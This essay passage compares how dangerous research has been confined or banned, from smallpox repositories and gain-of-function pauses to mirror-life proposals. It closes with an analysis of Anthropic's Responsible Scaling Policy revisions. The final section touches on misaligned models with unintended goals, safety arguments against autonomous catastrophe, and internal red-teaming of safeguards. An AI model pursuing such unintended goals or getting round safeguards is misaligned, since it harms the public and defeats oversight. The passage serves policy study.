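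American regulators approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021, and the committee noted that the programme was meeting its objectives. Yet WHO told its Executive Board in a 2024 report that the committee still considered live virus essential and did not expect further drugs to be developed quickly. The committee can reasonably reply that one or two drugs may not be enough, because doctors have seen resistance to tecovirimat in a few patients who needed long treatment for mpox, a related and usually milder disease. But a virus may become resistant to any new drug too, so this argument sets no obvious end point for work with live virus.

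Some supporters of destroying the virus, including D. A. Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, also hoped that the world would then treat possession as a crime, since anyone found with the virus after a worldwide deadline would have no innocent explanation. The best reply is that nobody could verify that every country had complied. The Soviet Union hosted an official repository while secretly making smallpox weapons, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its weapons programme. *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (Talk With Rattan, 2025) cites an American intelligence assessment that Russia probably still hides some virus for military use. If so, destroying the official stocks would leave the hidden one untouched.

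### Arguments for keeping them

The main argument for keeping the virus is that research on it helps develop vaccines and drugs, which reduce the harm from any outbreak, wherever the virus came from. Researchers can't ethically infect people with smallpox to test a drug, so tests on live virus and in animals provide much of the evidence. This work produced tecovirimat, the first drug approved for smallpox, and safer vaccines that countries have since used against mpox.

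Critics reply that researchers could do much of this work with related viruses, and that manufacturers can produce smallpox vaccine without variola virus. The benefits for mpox are also uneven. Vaccines have helped, but in two large trials reported in 2024, tecovirimat did not heal patients' sores faster than a placebo. Preparedness also depends on vaccine supply. WHO holds 2.8 million doses of smallpox vaccine, and member states have pledged another 27 million. Worldwide stocks were an estimated 600 to 700 million doses in 2019, but a study for WHO found that production capacity was falling.

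In 2014, Inger Damon of CDC and two colleagues made another argument, which Grant summarised in *Researchers*. They wrote that because scientists could now recreate the virus, further vaccine research was more necessary and the virus's "ultimate final destruction" was doubtful. Damon had an interest in the outcome because CDC held one of the two stocks, but she was right that the virus could be recreated. That also supports the case for destroying the stocks, since their destruction would be less final and a smaller loss if a government could recreate the virus in an emergency. WHO would first have to lift its ban on making the virus from DNA.

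On these arguments, the case for destroying the two smallpox collections has become stronger as the research has met its goals, but the likely benefit of destroying them has become smaller. In 1993, destruction might have removed most of the known ways for smallpox to return. Now it would remove two well-guarded sources but leave the risks from hidden stocks and from synthesis of the virus.

### Forgotten vials, a broken freezer and a rebuilt virus

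In 2014 a US Food and Drug Administration researcher clearing out a storage unit on the NIH campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus (variola) from the 1950s, as Grens describes in *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*. Sixteen vials had labels or other signs suggesting variola. CDC tested them and found live virus in six. Staff sequenced these samples, which included a previously unknown strain, and then destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses.

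The regime worked well once someone had found the vials, but by then they had sat for more than 30 years outside any high-containment laboratory, in a country that ran one of the two official repositories. This could happen without anyone lying, because a laboratory can't declare something it has forgotten, and freeze-dried virus can outlast the people who stored it. South Africa also kept cloned fragments of variola DNA until 2014, three decades after it destroyed its live virus, although people knew about those fragments.

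The freezer fault at CDC was much less serious. In April 2021 one of the two long-term stores failed, and staff moved its samples to another freezer until 2 August, when they returned them after repairs. CDC informed WHO in writing and said the move had followed established procedures. This is CDC's own account, and WHO's inspectors did not visit until the following May. But a spare freezer, an inventory and a duty to report are sensible protections against equipment failure, and the incident gives little reason to think the stock was in danger.

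The synthesis of horsepox virus exposed a deeper weakness in confining smallpox virus to named laboratories, because it suggested that smallpox virus might also be made from purchased DNA. In January 2018 David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues reported that they had produced live horsepox virus from pieces of DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Horsepox virus does not cause smallpox, but it belongs to the same family as smallpox virus and has a genome of similar size. Evans had told WHO's committee about the work in 2016. He had served on the committee and twice inspected CDC's smallpox repository.

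The experiment broke none of WHO's rules on variola DNA, because it used a different virus. But it showed that a skilled team could probably remake variola virus without access to the laboratories in Atlanta or Koltsovo. WHO's advisers had concluded in 2015 that advances in making DNA had raised the risk of smallpox returning. According to the committee, a laboratory in one country also rebuilt the COVID-19 virus from its sequence before the first case was reported there, though that virus has a much smaller genome than variola.

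Rebuilding a poxvirus still takes unusual skill, so the two repositories remain useful. But their locks and guards protect against theft and accidents, not synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order are now as important a point of control as the repositories. Many of them check orders for dangerous sequences, but WHO's inspectors have no authority over them.

### Other agents held at approved sites

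Governments have used similar restrictions for three other viruses, with different numbers of sites.

| Virus | Still spreading? | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Variola | No | Two laboratories named by the World Health Assembly |
| Rinderpest | No | A small group of internationally approved facilities |
| Poliovirus | Yes, though two of the three wild types are gone | Dozens of laboratories and vaccine factories |
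| Foot-and-mouth | Yes, in much of Africa and Asia | Sites that each national government permits |

Rinderpest, a cattle disease, is the closest parallel to smallpox. The UN's food agency and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared it eradicated in 2011. They asked countries to destroy their samples or send them to approved facilities, of which there are still only a few. The Pirbright Institute in England, an approved facility with more than 3,000 samples, destroyed its main collection in 2019 after sequencing it.

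Poliovirus is harder to confine because manufacturers grow large amounts of it to make vaccine. WHO asks countries to reduce the number of sites that hold the virus and certify those that remain, but cutting the number to two would disrupt the vaccine supply. In 2014 a vaccine factory in Belgium accidentally released 45 litres of concentrated live poliovirus into the sewers. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, probably because most people in the area had been vaccinated.

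Foot-and-mouth virus is still common in nature, so confining it is meant to protect countries that have eliminated the disease. For decades US law kept the live virus off the mainland, and scientists studied it on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. In 2008 Congress allowed the work to move to a new laboratory in Kansas. The 2007 leak from Pirbright's drains showed that limiting the virus to a few sites is little help if one of them is badly maintained.

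The United States once had a numbered class for agents of this kind. CDC's 1974 *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* had five classes, which NIH reproduced in its first guidelines for genetic engineering in 1976. Class 4 contained the agents most dangerous to people. Class 5 contained foreign animal pathogens that the law or the Department of Agriculture kept out of the country, including foot-and-mouth and rinderpest viruses. Many of these rarely or never infect people.

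Class 5 therefore marked a legal restriction, not a greater danger than Class 4, and a laboratory could not qualify for it by improving its containment. When American authorities introduced the biosafety levels in the 1980s, they stopped at four and dealt with restricted animal pathogens separately. This was clearer because a single scale no longer combined a laboratory's level of containment with its permission to hold an agent.

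### When confinement to named sites works

Confinement to named sites works best when the hazard exists in few physical copies that people can find and count. Smallpox nearly met this condition around 1980, since the disease had been eradicated and most laboratories knew what they had. The forgotten vials show that the count was incomplete even then. Such a regime needs repeated searches of old stores and a way to report finds without fear of punishment.

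Confinement also depends on new copies being difficult to make elsewhere. This was true of variola virus in 1980 and is much less true now. The same condition matters for proposals to confine advanced AI to a few sites. If others can make the hazard themselves, restrictions have to cover the materials and equipment they would need, which is a larger and more intrusive task than guarding stocks at two laboratories.

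A hazard confined to named laboratories should be one that few people need for everyday work. Smallpox research involves only a handful of projects a year, whereas polio vaccine factories need large quantities of live poliovirus. If a rule cuts off a product that many people depend on, governments will make exceptions, and each exception adds another site that holds the hazard.

Someone outside the sites must be able to inspect them and refuse permission, and the countries involved need a reason to cooperate. For smallpox, that reason has partly been mutual suspicion, since the United States and Russia each learn something about the other's stock by accepting inspections of their own. WHO can't force either country to continue, and the American withdrawal from WHO has weakened the arrangement, even though the 2026 inspection went ahead.

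Finally, if the sites are meant to be temporary, the rules should say what has to happen before the stocks are destroyed, and people who don't run the laboratories should judge whether it has happened. The requirement for a second smallpox drug with a different mechanism was specific enough to check, but nobody had made it a binding condition for destruction. When regulators approved such a drug, the research programme moved on to further drugs.

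## Biological research that was banned instead of contained

Scientists or governments have banned some experiments because they decided that even the best laboratory wasn't safe enough. The first bans, on certain kinds of genetic engineering, lasted about six years and ended when tests showed less danger than biologists had feared. American restrictions on making pathogens more dangerous have changed repeatedly since 2014, largely because people disagree about which experiments to restrict. Since 2024 many scientists have also opposed the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make.

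### Recombinant DNA and the 1976 prohibitions

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria, which they call cloning. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked colleagues to pause some of this work, while acknowledging that its concern was based on potential rather than demonstrated risks. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss what should follow, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

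*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended graded containment for most experiments, with four levels from minimal to high risk. The two higher levels required physical barriers and also biological ones, such as bacteria that multiply poorly outside a laboratory. But the conference participants agreed that some experiments "ought not to be done with presently available containment facilities". These were cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of culture that could make harmful products.

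The participants supported the ban because nobody knew how long laboratory bacteria survived outdoors, or whether the added DNA would help them. They applied it only to work under the containment available at the time, and listed the questions that researchers needed to answer. They thought some of the hazards might prove smaller than they feared.

The Asilomar statement bound nobody, but NIH turned it into rules for the scientists it funded. It announced them on 23 June 1976 after a year and a half of committee work, as the biochemist Maxine Singer recounted that autumn. The NIH Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, of which P4 resembled today's BSL-4. Six kinds of experiment were off limits at every level:

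- cloning DNA from organisms in Classes 3, 4 and 5 of CDC's hazard classification, which included the plague bacterium, or from certain cancer-causing viruses
- making recombinant DNA that contained genes for potent toxins
- altering plant pathogens in ways likely to make them more virulent or able to infect more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes a drug resistance that they don't acquire naturally, if this could undermine a drug used in medicine or farming
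- growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA known to make harmful products

The Guidelines described these experiments as "not to be initiated at the present time". Only the ban on large cultures had an exception, which let NIH's advisory committee approve those of direct benefit to society. The ban on release followed from the scheme itself, which NIH based on keeping the altered organisms inside the laboratory.

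### How the prohibitions ended

In 1978 NIH revised the Guidelines so that its director could exempt any prohibited experiment, after advice from the committee and a period for public comment. Scientists used this process to clone parts of foot-and-mouth virus, a Class 5 agent, and in 1981 they reported an experimental vaccine made from one viral protein. In April 1982 NIH removed the list of prohibitions and instead required case-by-case approval for some of the experiments on it, including work with very potent toxins. The rule on drug resistance still requires case-by-case approval today.

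Several kinds of evidence persuaded NIH. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in gut infections reviewed what was known about *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain. They concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic pathogen, because it colonises the human gut poorly and lacks many of the traits that cause disease. Working in maximum containment, NIH scientists also put the genome of a mouse virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

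By then, many laboratories had also worked with recombinant DNA for years without a known illness, but that record was too short to rule out a rare disaster. The direct tests were more convincing, although they covered only particular bacteria and viruses. They justified relaxing the rules for work with weak laboratory strains more clearly than for every experiment on the list, so NIH had good reason to keep individual review for some of those experiments.

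After dropping its ban on environmental release, NIH approved a field test in 1983 of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. A federal judge blocked the test the next year because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. Researchers ran such tests in 1987, and no serious harm followed.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the Guidelines after nearly 50 years. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), the new rules would also cover unmodified agents that cause human disease, so coverage would no longer depend on the use of genetic engineering.

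### The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversial experiments make a pathogen more deadly, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board first recommended publishing the results with some details removed. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts how that compromise failed, leaving the board to choose between full publication and none. The board supported publication in 2012.

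In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated the risk of the experiments themselves. They used the record of American BSL-3 laboratories, which had about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, and assumed a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic if the virus spread easily between people. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Factoring in the deaths expected from such a pandemic, they calculated an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year one laboratory did this work.

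Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiments, replied that the general record was of little use in judging the risk at his laboratory, which used sealed cabinets and vaccinated its staff. He calculated that an accident there would start a pandemic less than once in billions of years. Neither estimate can be checked against experience. The general record may well overstate the risk at an unusually careful laboratory, but a calculation based on equipment easily leaves out the kind of human error that caused the BSL-4 infections in Taipei and at VECTOR.

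In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some of this research. The pause covered projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It excluded ordinary testing of natural strains, and an agency could exempt a project urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH stopped about 20 projects and later let roughly half resume, including some that adapted the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test drugs and vaccines.

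The pause was a true moratorium, because the government had said it would last until a new policy was adopted. An advisory board reported in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight. In December 2017 the health department introduced a special review panel for such studies, and NIH lifted the pause. Because the pause was tied to adopting a policy, work could restart without anyone showing that a laboratory accident had become less likely. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the next few years.

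### From pause to prohibition, 2024 to 2026

After the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government planned to extend special review to more experiments, though to fewer than it had first proposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump ordered its replacement the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

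The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for the suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was complete. Agencies could make exceptions but had to report each one to the White House science office. In June, NIH issued a notice on terminating or suspending such projects, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). NIH and other funders paused 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so critics saw little risk of a pandemic. The funders probably included tuberculosis projects because researchers create drug-resistant strains to learn how resistance arises.

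The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but the White House took more than fourteen months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes:

- making an agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
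- weakening useful immunity or a vaccine's protection against the agent
- making the agent resist drugs or other treatments, or evade detection
- making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues the agent infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Before applying for funding, a researcher must state in writing whether a project could fall under this definition. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they then prepare a fuller assessment. A single national review body examines that assessment, normally within 90 days, and recommends funding only if it finds the project is outside the banned category. In a declared emergency, or for work critical to national security,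 officials can request a faster review.

Unlike graded containment, this procedure doesn't let a researcher make a banned experiment eligible by moving it from a BSL-3 to a BSL-4 laboratory. The safety plan must change the experiment so that the banned result doesn't occur, and the policy explicitly forbids using the plan to permit dangerous work. If a project unexpectedly produces a result that may meet the definition, the researcher must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

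In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. But the ban did not produce a clear list of what could go ahead. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue detailed guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, showed at that time that projects NIH had previously identified remained paused until NIH set its own requirements.

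### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth generally uses only one form of each, while a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

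In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria (CNRS Le journal, *Alerte à la biologie miroir*). Some had earlier hoped to build mirror cells themselves. They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They did not ask anyone to stop making mirror molecules for medicine.

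A technical report of about 300 pages explains the potential danger of mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the natural forms. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and the enzymes that help break down an invader fit only the natural forms. People, animals and plants might therefore fail to fight off a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it also found enough food, it could persist in soil and water and infect many species, and nobody could treat or remove it across whole ecosystems.

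The group thought no level of containment was adequate, for three reasons. Physical barriers fail sooner or later through accident or theft, and a single release might be irreversible. Biological barriers, such as making the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, could fail through mutation, or someone could deliberately remove them. Once one laboratory had made a contained strain, other people would find it easier to make an uncontained one. In the earlier formula, the harm *H* is so large that no achievable release probability *p* would keep expected deaths within an acceptable limit.

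Critics point out that each step of this argument is an inference, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. Immune systems do respond to some mirror molecules, and a mirror bacterium might starve in nature because it couldn't use much ordinary food. The report argues that some nutrients have no mirror form, so mirror and ordinary bacteria could both use them, and that even partial immune evasion could be disastrous. The uncertainty supports caution more here than it did at Asilomar, because researchers in the 1970s could test the danger with weak strains, while the decisive test of a mirror bacterium would require making one. Researchers can, however, safely study how immune cells react to its separate molecules.

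Others object that a ban imposed so long before the technology exists could discourage useful chemistry. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, has argued that a distant possibility is no reason to halt the wider field. The warning's proposal already allows most of that chemistry, so the difficulty is deciding where to draw the line. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins, could help make new drugs but would also be a step towards a mirror cell. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues more generally that rules triggered by a named organism or a DNA sequence are poorly suited to synthetic cells, which range from chemical mixtures that can't reproduce to entities with their own genomes. Drawing on a report by the US National Academies, she favours rules based on what a system can do and how people will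 use it.

Official bodies moved quickly against mirror life, a hazard that doesn't yet exist. At a February 2025 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, many participants signed a statement against creating it. Later that year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 went further by denying federal money for creating mirror organisms. By September 2026, however, no government had passed a law against such research, according to 虎嗅网, and scientists still disagreed about whether to ban it now.

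The disagreement is mostly about the form of the rules. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says nearly everyone in the field considers creating mirror life a very bad idea. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists who want a ban or at least heavy restrictions. A ban would disrupt unusually little at this stage, because no company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria and no patient is waiting for one.

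### Objections to bans, and the replies

The most serious risk of a ban is that scientists may fail to develop a vaccine or drug. New pathogens keep emerging in nature, so the danger remains even if scientists avoid studying them. The American Society for Microbiology said the 2026 policy would impede the country's response to outbreaks, and one of its officers argued for investing in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Martonicz reported a similar warning from infectious disease experts in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

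Supporters of restrictions reply that researchers can often study a single viral protein or a harmless relative of the virus instead. The policy also allows the development of essential medical products, though whether that protects useful research depends on how quickly officials grant permission. The exemption for foot-and-mouth research after 1978 shows that a ban can allow vaccine research, but the long pause on tuberculosis projects shows that a broad ban can stop useful work while agencies are still writing the rules. The objection that bans block useful research is much weaker for mirror bacteria, because nobody needs a defence against an organism that neither nature nor people have produced.

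Vague definitions also make the effect of the 2026 policy hard to predict. Lipsitch, who has long supported tighter control, said it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, however, describes it as a single clear standard that replaces several subjective ones.

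The critics have the stronger argument about clarity. The policy does not quantify the "substantial risk" or "non-trivial likelihood" that brings a project under its rules. The serious harm it refers to can include trade losses or the spread of dangerous information. A footnote adds that officials should weigh the benefits for new medical products against the harm, so two reasonable reviewers could classify the same experiment differently.

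The 2014 wording had led to a similar dispute. NIH was funding experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan through the American group EcoHealth Alliance. In 2016 it decided that the pause did not cover these experiments because it did not expect them to make the viruses more dangerous to people. It required EcoHealth to report if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. In a later experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those given the original. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. A definition based on expected results is hard to apply because scientists do experiments to find out what the results will be.

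The usual alternative to judging research by its possible consequences is a list of named pathogens. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the policy moved from lists to the consequence-based approach. A list is easier to follow, but it misses a harmless microbe that someone makes dangerous. The two methods can work together if a list covers the common cases and a review body gives early, published rulings on the rest.

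Bans may also push work elsewhere. In 1978 a Harvard team that hoped to clone the human insulin gene flew to a British military laboratory because it couldn't get access to the maximum containment that American rules required. The move was fairly harmless because the British site was well protected. A ban could do more damage if it sent a dangerous project to a country with weak oversight, or to a private company that did not report it.

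American funding rules apply to some foreign laboratories, including Fouchier's, which received NIH money for its flu research. They don't stop work that another government or a private company pays for. The 2026 policy requires American institutions with federal grants to report risky research that other funders support, but it only encourages institutions without such grants to follow equivalent rules. The 2025 order had set a 180-day deadline for a plan to cover private research. More than a year later, the new policy left that question to a working group and said a complete ban would need further legislation.

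A ban in one country can still be worthwhile if that country pays for much of the research or if others follow. For mirror bacteria, an early agreement between a few major funders could slow progress considerably, because many laboratories would have to solve hard problems before anyone could make the bacteria. The agreement would become less effective as the techniques got cheaper.

### What made a ban precise, enforceable and revisable

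The bans and proposals differ in how clearly they defined the forbidden work, in the consequences for violators, and in the conditions for resuming the work.

| Measure | How people could tell what it covered | Means of enforcement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 NIH prohibitions | Named classes of agent and a 10-litre limit, plus some judgements | NIH funding | Experiments on survival and infection |
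| 2014 funding pause | Three viruses and an expected change | Federal funding | A new review policy |
| 2026 funding ban | Seven outcomes and a judgement of serious harm | Loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion, audits | Review at least every four years |
| Mirror-life proposal | A mirror organism that can live and reproduce | Refusal of funding, and laws if governments pass them | Strong evidence of safety |

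The 1976 rules were most precise where they relied on things a laboratory could check before an experiment, such as an agent's class or a culture's volume. The 10-litre limit was somewhat arbitrary, since nothing special happens at that volume, but every laboratory could obey it. For mirror life, the end point is clear, an organism that reproduces, but it is much less clear where to draw a limit among the steps leading up to it.

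Funding rules are enforceable because researchers and universities have a lot to lose. In 1981 NIH penalised Martin Cline, a Californian doctor who had used recombinant DNA in patients without approval, and he lost grants. The 2026 policy adds random checks of up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work isn't covered. That should discourage false declarations, but a reviewer can check only what an institution reveals, and the threat of losing grants doesn't deter a laboratory that doesn't need federal money.

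A useful review needs a list of questions to answer as well as a date. The Asilomar participants named the unknowns that justified their caution, and researchers then tested several of them, which gave NIH a reason to relax its rules. The four-year review of the 2026 policy has no comparable list. For mirror bacteria, governments could specify which findings about immunity and food supply would justify reconsidering whether to build them, and ask scientists with no stake in building the organisms to judge those findings.

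## How AI developers wrote their highest levels

AI developers, like the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, had to write rules for something nobody had built. They could often describe a dangerous future ability in some detail, but they didn't know which safeguards would make it acceptable. Anthropic promised to define the safeguards later, and eventually replaced its planned levels with a requirement for strong safety arguments. OpenAI's rules required a halt until it had specified the missing safeguards. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

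### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. By July 2026, the company had revised the policy eight times without fully defining ASL-4.

Anthropic first revised its policy in October 2024, and the changes suggest that detailed rules go out of date quickly. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, the company dropped the sixfold safety margin in its tests and a rule about how much computing power to use in drawing out a model's abilities. The 2023 policy had also called for the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. In the revision, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 and would only prompt more tests.

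Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to follow its original rules in some small ways. It finished one round of tests three days late. In one subject area, it did not design the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not measure that margin with confidence.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, added two thresholds beyond ASL-3. One covers models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other covers models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive together, so a model might become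 very good at research while remaining mediocre at biology.

This was a good reason to stop sorting abilities into levels, but it doesn't explain why the safeguards remained unspecified. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic expected the state-weapons threshold to require ASL-4 and left the details to "a future update". For a model that dramatically sped up AI progress, it required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to prevent states from stealing the weights, and said an even higher standard might be necessary.

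Anthropic still promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it, but this deadline was one level later than the original. Anthropic dropped the original schedule in March 2025, two months before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. By then it had partly kept its original promise by describing some of the abilities that would require ASL-4.

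### Why Anthropic gave up on lists for future levels

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The first of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

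The same problem affected tests of AI research ability. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so relied on more subjective judgements than it would have liked.

Anthropic's second reason was that governments had acted slowly. It had hoped that when a model crossed an important threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards too. Instead, it found policymakers more concerned with competitiveness and economic growth. Uncertain test results also weakened its case.

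Anthropic had implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but thought some requirements for higher levels might be impossible to meet without collective action. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

These reasons support different remedies. Unclear tests are a reason to apply safeguards early, as Anthropic had already done at ASL-3, and slow governments are a reason to lobby harder. Only the doubt that a company can build the safeguards by itself bears directly on what it should require of itself at the top level. A company with that doubt can still state what protection would be adequate and admit that it can't yet provide it.

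In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic turned the most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry. Each threshold now has two sets of safeguards, one that the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and another that it thinks every leading developer should meet. To meet the second set, a developer would need a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, rather than a fixed list of controls, because Anthropic had found such lists "overly rigid" for future abilities.

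The top threshold concerns models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. A developer of such a model should argue convincingly that:

- no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights
- employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use it to cause one
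- the model does not have dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own

Anthropic wrote that it could not "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry-wide standards. Its own plans for this threshold are more modest and include ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and public risk reports with at least one outside reviewer.

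It did commit to delaying its work in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing these highly capable models, it will wait until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has that lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when the commercial pressure to continue is greatest.

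### The critics' answer

Williams and Freund were particularly worried that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. A company that promises to stop and then releases a model without adequate safeguards can expect public criticism and perhaps regulation. The reaction would probably be weaker if the company instead published a report in which it called the risk unacceptable but defended the release. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

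Anthropic's old commitment seems to have been less firm than many people believed. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended this to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct the widespread impression that its promise was binding.

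In reply to the criticism, Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic benefits commercially from accepting it and would itself judge whether the situation had arisen.

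Williams and Freund largely accepted the argument and became more positive about the rewritten policy after studying it. They thought an honest account of what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it was likely to break. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they argued that, by its own reasoning, the company should press harder for regulation. They also thought it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

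Publishing goals and safety arguments gives outsiders something to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and Williams and Freund compared such arrangements to grading one's own homework.

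The safety arguments can also show where a company's confidence comes from. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case on misaligned models, which have goals their developer did not intend, into eight main claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The case therefore depends heavily on the first claim, and a list of completed security measures would not have revealed this.

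### Thresholds that kept moving

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. The April revision clarified that the company might pause in situations its commitments do not cover. The company now promises to "strongly consider" pausing when that would make its models safer, which leaves the decision to its leaders.

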